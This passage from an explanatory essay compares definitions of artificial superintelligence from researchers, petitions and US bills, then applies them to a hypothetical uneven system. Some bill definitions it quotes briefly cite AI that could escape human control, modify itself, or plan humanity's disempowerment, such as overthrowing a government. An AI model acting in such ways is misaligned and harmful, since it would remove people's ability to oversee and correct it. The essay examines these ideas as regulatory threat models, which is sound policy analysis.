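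No such person has ever lived, so the group imagines drawing as many people as necessary from parallel Earths. This assumes that the bell curve continues far beyond anyone we have measured, an assumption that fails even for height. A man 14.3 standard deviations above average would be about 2.75 metres tall, and if height followed the bell curve, we would never expect to see anyone close to that. But Robert Wadlow was 2.72 metres tall because his pituitary gland produced far too much growth hormone.

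The group also adjusts the median to the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the task. Otherwise a machine would need a smaller lead in professions that admit only very talented people, because the median there is close to the best.

Even with good measurements, some domains may not leave room for such a lead. An ASI would need a chess rating of about 5,650 to be twice as far above the human record as the record is above an average club player, but the ceiling is probably around 4,000. If we measure skill in rating points, then, nothing could be superintelligent at chess. The words "virtually all" allow for such exceptions, and under Yudkowsky's 2016 definition perfect play is enough.

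Chalmers's definition also requires measuring gaps in intelligence, while the definitions from Genewein and colleagues and from Ngo only require knowing who does better. Genewein and colleagues also require tenfold speed, but "ten times as fast" is meaningful because time has a true zero.

The AI Futures Project also has a more practical version, based on jobs. With three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, an ASI could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States with the required lead. An earlier milestone, *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, only requires a system to be as good as the top experts, and its job test has no required lead.

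### Percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank AI systems by the share of people they outperform.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | Better than half of skilled adults |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

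Morris and colleagues compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they compare them with people who are literate and fluent in English. They also distinguish narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, so it isn't an ASI, which must also be general. Only rank matters, so a general system slightly better than the best person at each task would count as an ASI, even if a team could beat it.

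A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks those are. They expect the necessary share to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. They also leave open which tools people may use in the comparison. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that a system isn't simply narrow or general and propose five levels of generality.

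Some definitions require even less. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a superhuman system must beat a representative human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any other. Human experts must also judge that it never plays below average. This is close to dominance, so the games don't have to be weighed against each other, but the result depends heavily on who is chosen as the representative player.

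Authors also use the same terms for different levels of ability. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "AGI" for the combined abilities of many top experts and "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. A system slightly better than every individual would be an ASI by Morris and colleagues' definition, but might not be an AGI by this one.

### Definitions for voters and legislators

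In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each of us separately, as in Morris and colleagues' definition, or all of us together, as in Ngo's. A law would need to be more precise about this than a petition, and a draft bill on data centres from Sanders's Senate office (2026) already quotes the statement's demand for a ban.

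US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before they had released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two definitions, and a system that meets either one is a superintelligence:

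- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The first definition is far less demanding than the researchers' definitions of ASI. Genewein and colleagues would call a system that matches the median person an AGI, not an ASI. "A broad range" also covers fewer tasks than "virtually all". If human performance means an average person's performance, the best models of 2026 may already qualify. MeriTalk describes the bill as a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", which sounds more demanding than the summary.

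Legislators who want to prevent something dangerous have good reason to set a low bar, since they should stop developers well before they reach it. But the bill's title could mislead people, because the bill would ban systems that few researchers call superintelligent.

### What a court or an inspector could check

The amount of computing power a company used is the easiest thing to check, because its records should show it. According to CongressDocket, a Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, covers "advanced" systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But computing is a poor measure of ability. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year. At that rate, after three years developers could match a system at the threshold with about 4% of the computing, and the rule wouldn't cover the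 new system. The bill defines superintelligence separately, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

A court could also check a percentile if it had a fixed test and a representative sample of skilled people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses how well definitions of AGI would help settle a dispute. It points out that Morris and colleagues' framework has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. A company and a regulator could therefore each choose a reasonable list of tasks and reach opposite verdicts.

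*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a more testable standard. A superintelligence must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, with scoring rules and cost accounting made public in advance. But a statistically significant margin can be tiny. A system that beat the experts in 51% of 10,000 trials would have such a margin while being barely better than they are.

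Nobody could run the comparisons that Genewein and colleagues or Ngo describe, which would require cutting a research field off from new technology for ten years or using the whole of humanity for one. A partial substitute is to see whether a machine can solve a problem that many experts have failed to solve for decades. If it can, it has probably outdone a large group on that problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one such problem, but there is no similar list of unsolved problems for running a hospital. An inspector could test whether a system can do particular jobs, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but not whether its lead over the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median. There is no safe way to test whether a system could overthrow a government.

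A ban on systems that outperform humans at "virtually all" tasks would also have a loophole. Morris and colleagues note that to show a system is below a given level, we only have to find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A company could therefore defend itself in court by pointing to its system's weaknesses, and would have a reason to leave some of them unfixed. A ban on systems that outperform humans at "a broad range" of tasks would close this loophole but cover many more systems.

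*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that policymakers instead watch for three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI could threaten national security even if it couldn't do everyday tasks such as folding clothes.

### One system under all the definitions

A hypothetical system solves problems in mathematics and programming that no person or team has been able to solve, but is only as good as the median professional at open-ended judgment, such as choosing whom to hire or which product to drop. A million copies of it run at once, each at about the speed of a person. Real models are uneven in a similar way, though their strengths and weaknesses are less neatly divided.

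| Definition | Is the system a superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Almost certainly not, but it is an AGI | It would have to beat large groups of experts at judgment too |
| Ngo | No, but perhaps a 1-hour AGI | Longer tasks depend more on judgment |
| AI Futures Project | No | At judgment, it is behind the best humans |
| Morris and colleagues | No, it is a competent AGI | Its level depends on most tasks, not on its best ones |
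| Chojecki | No | It has to win in every family of tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | It doesn't outperform people at essentially all tasks |
| *Exploring the Constraints* | It counts as superhuman if the representative player has median judgment | A draw at judgment is enough |
| Sanders and Casar | Yes | It matches people at judgment and exceeds them elsewhere |

Most of the disagreement is about judgment, where the system equals an ordinary professional. That is enough if it only has to match people, but not if it has to beat the best of them. Its lead in mathematics hardly affects the result, because under most of these definitions even an infinite lead wouldn't make up for median judgment.

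The million copies matter most for Genewein and colleagues, who treat them as one system. In a year, the copies do a million years of work, more than three times as much as 30,000 experts do in ten. Whether this improves their judgment depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy estimates next year's sales, and a share *ρ* of the variance in their errors is common to all of them. If *n* copies average their estimates, the typical error is

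$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

times that of one copy. With completely independent errors, a million copies would have a thousandth of the error. If half of the variance is common, the error falls only to 71%, which two independent advisers would achieve. Copies with the same training probably share many of their mistakes, whereas human experts with different careers share fewer. The copies could narrow the gap by each looking into different facts, but a million median advisers are unlikely to outdo the best experts at every kind of judgment.

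The AI Futures Project's milestones could give conflicting results. A top-human-expert-dominating AI must be as good as top experts at virtually all tasks, and the system clearly isn't. But it might pass that milestone's job test, because half of professionals have below-median judgment and still do their jobs.

Now suppose the system's judgment becomes slightly better than anyone's. Morris and colleagues would call it an ASI if it were also ahead at most other tasks. The AI Futures Project wouldn't, because it requires a lead of at least twice the gap between the median and the best. Genewein and colleagues might, if a million copies with excellent judgment could outdo a whole research field. The signatories of the 2025 statement would have to decide whether a slight lead is "significant".

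Under the approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, what the system can do matters more than whether it meets these definitions. Even the original version, with median judgment, would be better than any person at writing and analysing code, the main skill behind cyberattacks and much of AI research. A government would have good reason to worry about it, though it isn't a superintelligence under most of these definitions.
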